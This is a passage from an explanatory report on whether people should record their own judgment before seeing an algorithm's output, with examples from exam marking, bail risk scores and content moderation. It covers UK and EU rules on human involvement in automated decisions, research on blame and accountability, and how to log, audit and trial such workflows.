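A warning that a script is hard to mark could also appear early, because it prompts care without suggesting a high or low mark. The experienced teachers in Xiao's experiment rated the AI's confidence scores 4.8 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.7 for its explanations and 4.6 for its marks. With only five teachers, a difference of 0.2 amounts to one rating point in total, so this isn't evidence that confidence scores help most. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, warns that an AI's stated confidence doesn't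 necessarily reflect its accuracy. An exam board would have to check the warnings against its own scripts.

### What Ofqual allows

In Texas, the engine's mark is final for most written answers. But in September 2023 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, told awarding organisations (the bodies that run qualifications) that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would break its rules. Ofqual (2024) gives two reasons in its policy paper on AI. The rules require human judgment in marking decisions, and AI marking might be unfair because of bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency. Ofqual does see opportunities for AI to complement human marking and check its quality.

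Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who marks work, or reviews marking, by judging it against set criteria. The ban on AI as the sole marker also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves. A teacher who reviews an AI's mark could count as an assessor, but one who clicks "approve" without judging the work probably would not.

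Williamson's paper, which Ofqual published in January 2026, bears more directly on the order of marking. Williamson says in the summary that AI may not be the sole marker, but later writes "sole or primary marker". The difference matters when an AI marks every script and an examiner then approves or changes each mark. Williamson treats this kind of arrangement, with a person as second marker, as one in which the AI is the primary marker, so it would break the rules under the wider wording but not the narrower one. The wider wording would still allow an examiner to mark first and an AI to check her marks. Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is enough, and the 2024 policy doesn't specify whether an examiner may see an AI's mark before giving her own.

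Ofqual replaced that policy on 16 July 2026. In the summary of the new version, Ofqual promises to enable safe innovation and keep regulation proportionate. The new version probably still requires a human marker. RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* says that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow. But RM sells assessment software and doesn't quote the rule on marking, so an exam board should rely on the July text.

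In January 2026, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for checking quality and training markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". The same week, the chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking (Schools Week, *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*). In a speech that July, he said that AI makes mistakes and reflects biases when it marks, but that it was already cutting costs and improving accuracy elsewhere in the qualifications system (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*).

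*Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) proposes a similar role for AI, as a "second grader" that flags inconsistent marks for review. The examiner's first mark is then independent of the AI's, but the review may not be. If the flagged script goes back to the same examiner with the AI's mark attached, she has to decide how far to move from her 18 towards the AI's 14. If it goes to a senior examiner who sees neither mark, the board gets a second independent mark.

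## Who answers for the decision, and what the record shows

When a candidate disputes a mark, or a defendant disputes a bail decision, someone has to explain who decided and on what basis. In a human-first workflow, the organisation can show a timestamped record of the person's judgment from before they saw the algorithm's. How much that helps depends on what the record proves, what the law requires, and how people behave when they know others may read it.

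### What a time-stamped first judgment proves

Take the judge who recorded 40, saw a risk score of 60 and ended on 46. Suppose the court's software logged the three numbers at 10:02, 10:03 and 10:05, and nobody could edit the log. The court then knows that she had an estimate before the score appeared on her screen and that she moved 6 points afterwards. (This assumes that she hadn't already seen the score elsewhere, such as in the prosecutor's papers.)

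The log doesn't show that she read the file carefully. An entry made four seconds after she opened the file is good evidence that she rushed, but a ten-minute gap is only weak evidence of care, because she may have been on the phone. The log also doesn't show that the score caused the change, since she may have noticed something on her second look. A written reason for the change helps a little, though people can easily come up with reasons afterwards.

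The court can learn more from many cases than from one. If an official's first estimates are about the same for people with no record and people with ten convictions, she probably isn't using the files.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". The article applies only if there is a decision, no person played a meaningful part in it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be "not a token review", so an employee who approves every score doesn't exempt the decisions from Article 22.

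The Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA produced the credit scores, and banks decided on the loans. The court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion rested on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

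The legal status of a score can therefore depend on how people use it, which an algorithm-first record shows poorly. Suppose a company's engine fails 100 exam scripts and a college's teachers confirm 96 of the fails. If the teachers had marked the scripts first and failed 90 of them, they might have changed as few as 6 marks to fail after seeing the engine's. If they had first failed only 55, they would have changed at least 41. The college draws on the engine much more strongly in the second case, for the same final results. No court seems to have ruled on evidence of this kind, so its legal value is uncertain.

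Breaking Article 22 can lead to large fines. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported that Uber's software automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings. According to the Dutch authority, human review must be effective and able to change the outcome, and Uber's was not (Mondaq, *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*). Uber has appealed. A platform that closes the account of someone who earns a living there could face a similar complaint.

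Article 22 may change. Rijo notes that the European Commission has tried to change the reading of it as a prohibition. But the present article still applies, because by 21 October 2026 the Council had agreed only on a negotiating position on the GDPR changes, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

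The UK has replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a framework of safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

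In March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposed criteria for human involvement in automated decisions. Under the draft guidance in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. The organisation should also keep a record of the person's involvement. A time-stamped first judgment would be a good start to that record, but the draft doesn't require one.

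The order might still matter, as a recruitment case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows. A manager could see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. She looked closely at the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though she made the final click. Hiding the ratings until she had assessed each candidate would have removed the shortcut, but she would have had to read every application. The ICO would also accept her employer treating the rejections as automated and applying the safeguards.

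Mechanical combination fits the draft criteria badly. If a formula averages an examiner's 18 with an engine's 14, the examiner has influenced the result, but nobody has the authority to change the 16. Under the draft, a person who only enters data for a system to decide on also isn't meaningfully involved. An exam board could reply that a mark is a judgment rather than data, but the draft doesn't cover this. The board could let a senior examiner change the average, though it might lose some accuracy if she did so too often.

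None of this is final. The consultation closed in May 2026, and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems for certain listed uses, such as assessing students and assisting judges, as "high-risk". Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the output and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias". A warning and some training might satisfy this last requirement, since the article doesn't say when the overseer should first see the output.

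These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including exams and courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Article 14 prescribes a procedure for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but they may see the system's match before making their own judgment.

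The Act comes closest to favouring a human-first workflow in Article 6(3). A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it only looks for deviations from earlier decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The preamble's example is a tool that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern. An exam board could therefore have fewer duties if its examiners mark first and the AI only flags unusual marks. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and evaluating pupils from their scripts might count as profiling.

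| | GDPR Article 22 | UK rules | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of events or sales | No, because they aren't decisions about a person | No, for the same reason | Not normally |
| Risk scores in criminal cases | No; a separate EU directive applies | Parallel rules for law enforcement | Probably, from December 2027 |
| Content moderation | Possibly, if someone loses an account or income | Possibly, on the same grounds | Not as a listed use |
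| Essay marking | Yes, if the mark matters enough and no person is meaningfully involved | The ICO lists awarding grades as possibly significant | Yes, from December 2027, unless exempt |

None of the three applies to the American courts that use the PSA. Their nearest equivalent is *Loomis*, which regulates a judge's reasons rather than the order in which she sees information. The Digital Services Act's rule on appeals doesn't specify an order either. No rule described here requires a person to judge before seeing the algorithm's answer.

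### Whom people blame

Legal scholars have long worried that officials will use algorithms to avoid blame for their decisions, and Albright explains what happened in Kentucky the same way. Harry Surden argues that judges have reason not to override a high score, because the score stays on file. Officials outside the courts may feel the same pressure. A school therapist told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to go against an AI's assessment that a student might be suicidal, because of the potential liability.

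*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether the public assigns blame this way. In its first study, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge had no advice. In others, an algorithm recommended probation and she agreed, or it recommended prison and she overrode it. Further versions included advice from a probation officer, either alongside the algorithm's or in place of it.

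Following the algorithm's wrong recommendation did not protect the judge from blame. Respondents blamed her more than a judge who decided alone, by about 9 per cent of the scale if she had followed the algorithm and about 6 per cent if she had overridden it. They blamed the algorithm too, but this didn't reduce their blame of the judge. The effects were small, the difference between following and overriding was not statistically significant, and neither choice made respondents less willing to vote for her. In a second study with 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but smaller and no longer significant.

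Blame varied with respondents' trust in experts. Those who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33 per cent more than those who trusted them least when she overrode the algorithm, and about 17 per cent less when she followed it. A judge may therefore be right to fear overriding a score if the people she answers to trust experts a great deal.

Ozer and colleagues also found signs that respondents saw a judge who followed the algorithm as abdicating her responsibility. They attribute about two-thirds of the extra blame in the second study to this perception, but there may have been no extra blame to explain, and they warn that the result isn't very robust.

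These results don't refute Albright. Judges act on the blame they expect, and they may expect it from newspapers or election opponents rather than from a typical survey respondent. The story also covered only one kind of mistake, a release that ended in a death. Respondents might react differently to a judge who followed an algorithm and jailed a harmless person.

None of the versions had the judge record a first answer, and no published experiment outside medicine seems to have tested how observers judge someone who drops a correct answer to follow an algorithm. If people dislike judges handing decisions to an algorithm, they would probably blame a judge who changed a correct answer more than one who agreed with the algorithm from the start. Hindsight would increase the blame, because the log would show that her first answer was right. But the log would also show that she had used her own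 judgment, which respondents seemed to want.

### Does a record make people defensive?

A record of first answers could therefore do harm. A judge who expects a lawyer to compare her first estimate of 40 with her final 46 may leave the first one unchanged, or may enter a safe 50 every time. An examiner may defend a first mark because changing it looks like admitting a mistake. In Almog's experiment, workers switched to the AI's answer less often, and were less accurate, when an evaluator could see whether they switched.

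Older research on accountability supports the same conclusion. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability*, had people write down their thoughts on controversial issues either before or after stating a position. People who expected to justify themselves and had already taken a position tended to defend it. People who had not yet taken a position and didn't know what their audience thought considered the issue from more sides. Asking someone to commit to a judgment, then revise it and explain the revision, is uncomfortably similar to asking them to justify a position they have already taken.

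But it matters what people have to answer for. They can be held accountable for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they made it (process accountability). In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw studied people who had already invested in a product that then did badly. Participants who expected to be evaluated on how they decided put less additional money into it than those who expected to be evaluated on the results. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), concludes that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion, don't know their audience's views, and expect the audience to care about accuracy and process.

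A human-first workflow can meet the first condition, because staff can know before opening the file that someone may ask how they reached both answers. It fails the second if managers openly favour agreement with the algorithm. Counting how often each person switches is a poor form of process accountability because it doesn't distinguish good reasons for switching from bad ones.

Outcome accountability isn't always worse. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Those who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their process, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters regularly get outcomes to learn from, while judges, moderators and markers don't. In court, one terrible release can also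 outweigh hundreds of sound decisions, so there is a stronger case there for examining how decisions were made.

Process accountability can also become a formality. In Kentucky, for example, judges could override a recommendation by saying "flight risk". Staff who must explain every change from their first answer may learn to repeat one acceptable phrase, or stop changing their answers to avoid the paperwork.

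The fear of litigation has some basis. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data, and a recorded first mark probably is too. A candidate who obtained it might learn that the examiner first gave 18 and then lowered the mark to 16.8 after seeing the AI's 14. That would be awkward to explain if a panel later agreed with the 18. But discarding first answers also carries legal risks. The college whose teachers confirmed 96 of the engine's 100 fails would still have to show that they had done more than approve them, without the first marks that would have been its best evidence.

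## Setting up the workflow and testing whether it works

If a platform wants its moderators to judge each appealed post before they see the classifier's output, it has to decide what the moderators record, when the software locks their answer, how it reveals the output, who or what makes the final decision, and what goes into the log. A court, an exam board or a forecasting team faces the same choices.

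### Recording and locking the first answer

A yes-or-no answer is quick and matches the decision the moderator has to make, but it hides small changes of mind. A probability shows those changes and can go straight into a formula, though people who don't usually think in percentages may type 50 or 80 without much thought. Tsuchiya and Baba combined a yes-or-no prediction with a confidence rating on a seven-point scale. A written reason shows what the moderator noticed but takes time, so the platform might ask for one on a random tenth of posts.

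The form should also let people say that they can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice reduced the share of answers that suspended judgment by 30 percentage points. A moderator's doubts may therefore go unrecorded unless the platform asks about them before showing the algorithm's verdict.

The software should then lock the moderator's answer, along with the times she opened the post and entered her judgment. If she could edit the answer later, she might change it to match the algorithm's verdict, and the log would lose its value, including in a legal dispute. She can report a misclick in a separate field. Nothing on the screen, such as a coloured border or the post's place in the queue, should hint at the verdict before her answer is locked.

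### Revealing the verdict and settling the decision

The platform can show the classifier's verdict on every post or only when it differs from the moderator's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) let people revise a judgment after seeing an AI's. They did so 32.7 per cent of the time when the AI's judgment differed from theirs and 0.3 per cent when it matched. Showing only the verdicts that differ would therefore save time and lose almost no revisions. But moderators would then see the classifier's verdict only when it went against their own, which might lower their opinion of the classifier.

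Some people will click past the AI's verdict without reading it. Before participants could continue, Tsuchiya and Baba made them select the features that the AI had highlighted. This would be too slow for every post, but a platform could do it occasionally.

If the moderator makes the final decision, the form can start with the moderator's first answer, the algorithm's answer or nothing filled in. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants saw the question again with their own first choice filled in, and could confirm or change it. Filling in the first choice prevents the algorithm's answer from becoming the default, but makes that choice slightly easier to keep than to change. An empty form takes equal effort either way. The difference in effort matters because workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues rejected fewer of the AI's figures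 when each rejection required extra typing.

A formula removes this problem, but the platform needs past cases to choose the weights and a separate way for moderators to report a decisive fact. Disagreements can instead go to a second person who sees neither answer. This requires no past data but takes more staff time. In the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, 22 to 49 per cent of cases needed this tiebreaker.

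The choice of tiebreaker also matters. When the first person came from the least accurate third, the procedure beat giving that person AI advice by 17 percentage points with a tiebreaker from the most accurate third, but did 1 point worse with one from the least accurate third. A platform with a few excellent moderators should therefore use them as tiebreakers.

The log should record both answers, the confidence ratings, the times, the classifier's output and version, and what appeared on the screen. The version matters because an update can change the classifier's accuracy. An organisation that collects numerical answers should also decide how to calculate the weight of advice before looking at the data, because different methods can give different results. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the weight on a personal AI's recommendation was 0.55 when estimated by least squares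 and 0.41 when averaged across participants.

### Auditing 200 disagreements

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance only where the first answer and the advice differ. With yes-or-no answers, one of the two must then be right, so there are four possible outcomes. A person who was wrong can switch to the correct advice (correct AI reliance) or keep the wrong answer (under-reliance). A person who was right can keep the correct answer (correct self-reliance) or switch to the wrong advice (over-reliance). Two ratios summarise them:

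relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose moderators judge 1,000 appealed posts and disagree with the classifier on 200 (these figures are invented). A panel of experts then judges the posts without seeing either answer.

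| | Moderator switched | Moderator kept first answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right, moderator wrong at first | 52 | 78 | 130 |
| Moderator right at first, classifier wrong | 14 | 56 | 70 |

Relative AI reliance is 52/130, or 0.40, and relative self-reliance is 56/70, or 0.80. By switching, the moderators corrected 52 mistakes and made 14 new ones, a net gain of 38 correct decisions. If they and the classifier were both right on 740 of the 800 posts where they agreed, the moderators' accuracy rose from 81.0 per cent (740 + 70) to 84.8 per cent (740 + 52 + 56). The classifier alone would have reached 87.0 per cent (740 + 130).

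The two ratios have to be read together. Someone who switches at random in 30 per cent of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of about 0.3 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.7. The ratios therefore add up to about 1 for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad, and to more than 1 for anyone who can. For these moderators, the sum is 1.2.

This check changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right on half the reviews they saw. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 0.72, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 0.30, so people kept their first answers about as often when they were wrong (70 per cent) as when they were right (72 per cent). Their accuracy fell slightly after the advice, from 55.5 to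 53.9 per cent. When the AI also highlighted the words that influenced its classification, the two ratios added up to 1.08 and accuracy rose from 53.9 to 56.3 per cent.

Simpler measures can mislead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports the agreement fraction (the share of final answers that match the AI's) and the switch fraction (the share of disagreements in which people adopt the AI's answer). In the audit these are 86.6 and 33 per cent, but both would rise if moderators accepted more of the classifier's mistakes.

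The same log shows how well other procedures would have done on the 200 posts. Suppose the moderators had said they were certain about 50 of the posts and were right about 30 of those.

| Procedure | Right where the classifier was right (130) | Right where the moderator was right at first (70) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every first answer | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Moderators revise | 52 | 56 | 108 |
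| Second blind reviewer decides | 92 | 33 | 125 |
| Follow the classifier | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Follow the classifier unless the moderator was certain | 110 | 30 | 140 |

The second reviewer's row is based on the assumption that second reviewers would be right as often as the tiebreakers in Berger and colleagues' datasets. The last rule performs best because moderators who said they were certain were right more often than the classifier. The platform could not have used this rule without collecting confidence ratings. It would still have to test the rule on new posts, since a rule chosen to fit these 200 posts will perform better on them than on others.

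### Signs that the routine is failing

The most common failure is probably that moderators enter a token first answer just to see the algorithm's verdict. Signs of this include very short response times and the same answer repeated across many posts. Speed alone is weak evidence, because obvious spam takes three seconds to recognise, so the platform should also check whether a moderator's accuracy falls on the posts she answers fastest. One remedy is to withhold the verdict on a random tenth of posts and use the moderator's first answer as the decision. If moderators don't know which posts these are, they have a reason to take every first answer seriously.

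First answers can also drift towards the algorithm's as people learn to predict it. Glickman and Sharot's participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder and half happier. Participants called 49.9 per cent of the sets sad before they saw any answers from an AI biased towards "sad". After they began seeing the AI's answers, the share of "sad" among their first answers rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block to 61.4 per cent in the last. They gave each first answer before seeing the AI's answer on that set, so locking the answer did not prevent the bias.

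Drift in first answers can be an improvement. In the study by von Felten and colleagues, first answers moved towards the mistakes of a tool that predicted one disease too often, but became more realistic with a tool that lacked that bias. To tell improvement from copied mistakes, a platform can track how often first answers match the classifier on posts it gets wrong. If the share rises from 40 per cent in January to 55 per cent in June, moderators are adopting its mistakes. For comparison, the platform needs first answers from before the launch and, ideally, from a few moderators who never see the classifier's verdicts.

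Some moderators will never revise their judgments after seeing the classifier's. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) propose in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* that people first decide whether to use advice at all, and then how much weight to give it. On this account, a moderator who never revises may have dismissed the classifier from the start, in which case better explanations on individual posts won't change her mind. She may also be right not to revise, if the classifier is usually wrong when they disagree.

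Others will adopt the classifier's verdict at every disagreement. Their relative AI reliance is 1 and their relative self-reliance is 0, so their first answers have no effect on the decision. If the classifier is much better than they are, this reduces accuracy only slightly, but the platform is paying for a review that changes nothing. The platform should use their first answers in a formula or send the disagreements to someone else.

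Either pattern may come from the tool rather than the person. With von Felten's biased tool, 39 of 46 people mostly kept their own answers, but only 7 of the same 46 did so with the balanced tool. Both tools were right on half of the cases shown. If a moderator seems stubborn, her manager should check the classifier for a consistent bias before retraining her.

People revise a few answers for reasons unrelated to the advice. Glickman and Sharot's participants changed 4 per cent of their answers when given a second chance with no adviser. A workplace could measure its own rate by borrowing a method from the abstention experiment, in which participants sometimes saw only the message "No advice available" before answering again.

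### Testing one order against the other

The platform has to run both the human-first and algorithm-first workflows to learn which works better, because it can't tell from the log of one how the other would have done. The software should choose the order at random when a moderator opens a post, so that nobody can predict it. In the human-first group, the classifier's verdict appears after the moderator's judgment is locked, and in the algorithm-first group it appears with the post. Everything else should be the same, including the wording of the verdict and what moderators know about the classifier's accuracy.

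The platform can separate the effect of order from the effect of looking at each post twice by asking the algorithm-first group to confirm its answers after a second look. If it only wants to know which routine works better, it can skip this step and count the extra time against the judgment-first routine.

The main comparison should be the accuracy of final decisions, because one group's lead in accuracy on the first answer can mostly disappear by the second, as it did in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment. The platform can't compare relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance between the two orders, because nobody in the algorithm-first group records an unaided answer.

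The platform should report results separately for posts the classifier got right and posts it got wrong, and the break-even rule also needs these separate figures. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why. When an AI's advice came with explanations, people relied on it appropriately in more cases, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) than without them (40.0 per cent). The explanations made people follow the AI slightly more, with no sign that they made people better at telling when it was wrong.

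The trial also needs to compare the two orders with the classifier alone and with a fixed rule. The platform can calculate both comparisons from the human-first group's log without collecting more data. Without them, the platform might adopt the better of the two orders even though the classifier or the rule would do better than either.

### Randomising posts or moderators

If the software randomises by post, every moderator works in both orders, so differences in skill largely cancel out. But a moderator who has to judge half of her posts before seeing the algorithm's judgment may start forming her own view first on the rest too, and the test would then understate the difference between the orders. This carry-over may have happened in the Dane County trial. Randomising by moderator avoids it, but an unusually good moderator in one group can distort the result.

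In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Lydia Liu (2025) show how much this choice could matter in trials that vary whether judges see a score. In one of their models, judges follow a score more readily the more often they see one. Suppose the share of recommendations a judge follows despite disagreeing with them is 20 per cent plus 0.4 times the percentage of her cases that come with a score, and that following every recommendation would add 10 detentions per 100 defendants. If she sees scores in half of her cases, she follows 40 per cent of the recommendations she disagrees with, and the trial finds 4 extra detentions per 100 defendants. If she saw scores in all her cases, she would follow 60 per cent, and the true effect of the policy would be 6 extra detentions per 100.

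The bias can also go the other way. In a second model, judges tire of "high risk" warnings and respond less as they see more of them, so randomising by case makes the effect look larger than it would be under full use. In a third, judges respond less after seeing the tool make mistakes. Raji and Liu simulated these models with data from the Dane County trial, and for one group of defendants, different ways of assigning scores to judges changed the estimated effect as much as tenfold. Because the models rest on assumptions about how judges behave, the simulations show errors that could occur but don't establish that they did. Raji and Liu also point out that a common check for carry-over, reshuffling the order of cases, can miss this kind because it leaves the share of cases with a score unchanged.

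A trial that compares the two orders avoids part of the problem, since both groups see the verdict on every post, but habits can still carry over from one order to the other. A large platform could measure this by assigning a third of its moderators to each order permanently and having the rest switch between orders from post to post. If the results of the two orders differ less among the moderators who switch, carry-over is the likely reason.

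### How many decisions a five-point difference takes

Suppose the platform expects final decisions to be right 80 per cent of the time in one order and wants to detect a rise to 85 per cent in the other. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference, it needs

decisions per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. This gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 903 decisions per group. Halving the difference to 2.5 points raises the number to about 3,800, which matters because the differences in the risk-score experiments were small.

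The formula treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same person resemble each other. Beck and colleagues allowed for such overlap by multiplying their sample by 1.25. When a trial randomises by person, the multiplier is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With 50 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs about 3,115 decisions from 63 moderators. More decisions per moderator help only up to a point, because each group needs at least 45 moderators (903 × 0.05) however many posts they judge. A court with six commissioners can't run such a trial and would have to randomise by case.

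A platform can save its experts' time by giving each post to two moderators, one who judges it before seeing the classifier's result and one who sees the result first. If their final yes-or-no decisions match, both are right or both are wrong, so the post doesn't affect the difference in accuracy between the two orders. The experts need to judge only the posts on which the moderators disagree. If that happens on 20 per cent of posts, about 625 posts are enough before any allowance for overlap, and the experts read about 125 of them. They would also have to judge a random sample of the other posts to show how often the classifier is wrong. An exam board could do the same with scripts, but a court can't hold the same bail hearing twice.

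Measuring the effect on the classifier's mistakes alone requires a much larger trial. If moderators are right about half the time on those posts, detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 1,560 mistakes per group, or 7,800 posts per group if the classifier is wrong on a fifth of them. The platform could instead use old posts with known answers and include more of the classifier's mistakes, as Schemmer and colleagues did. It would then have to reweight the results to match the real error rate, and moderators who noticed the extra mistakes might trust the classifier less than they would at work.
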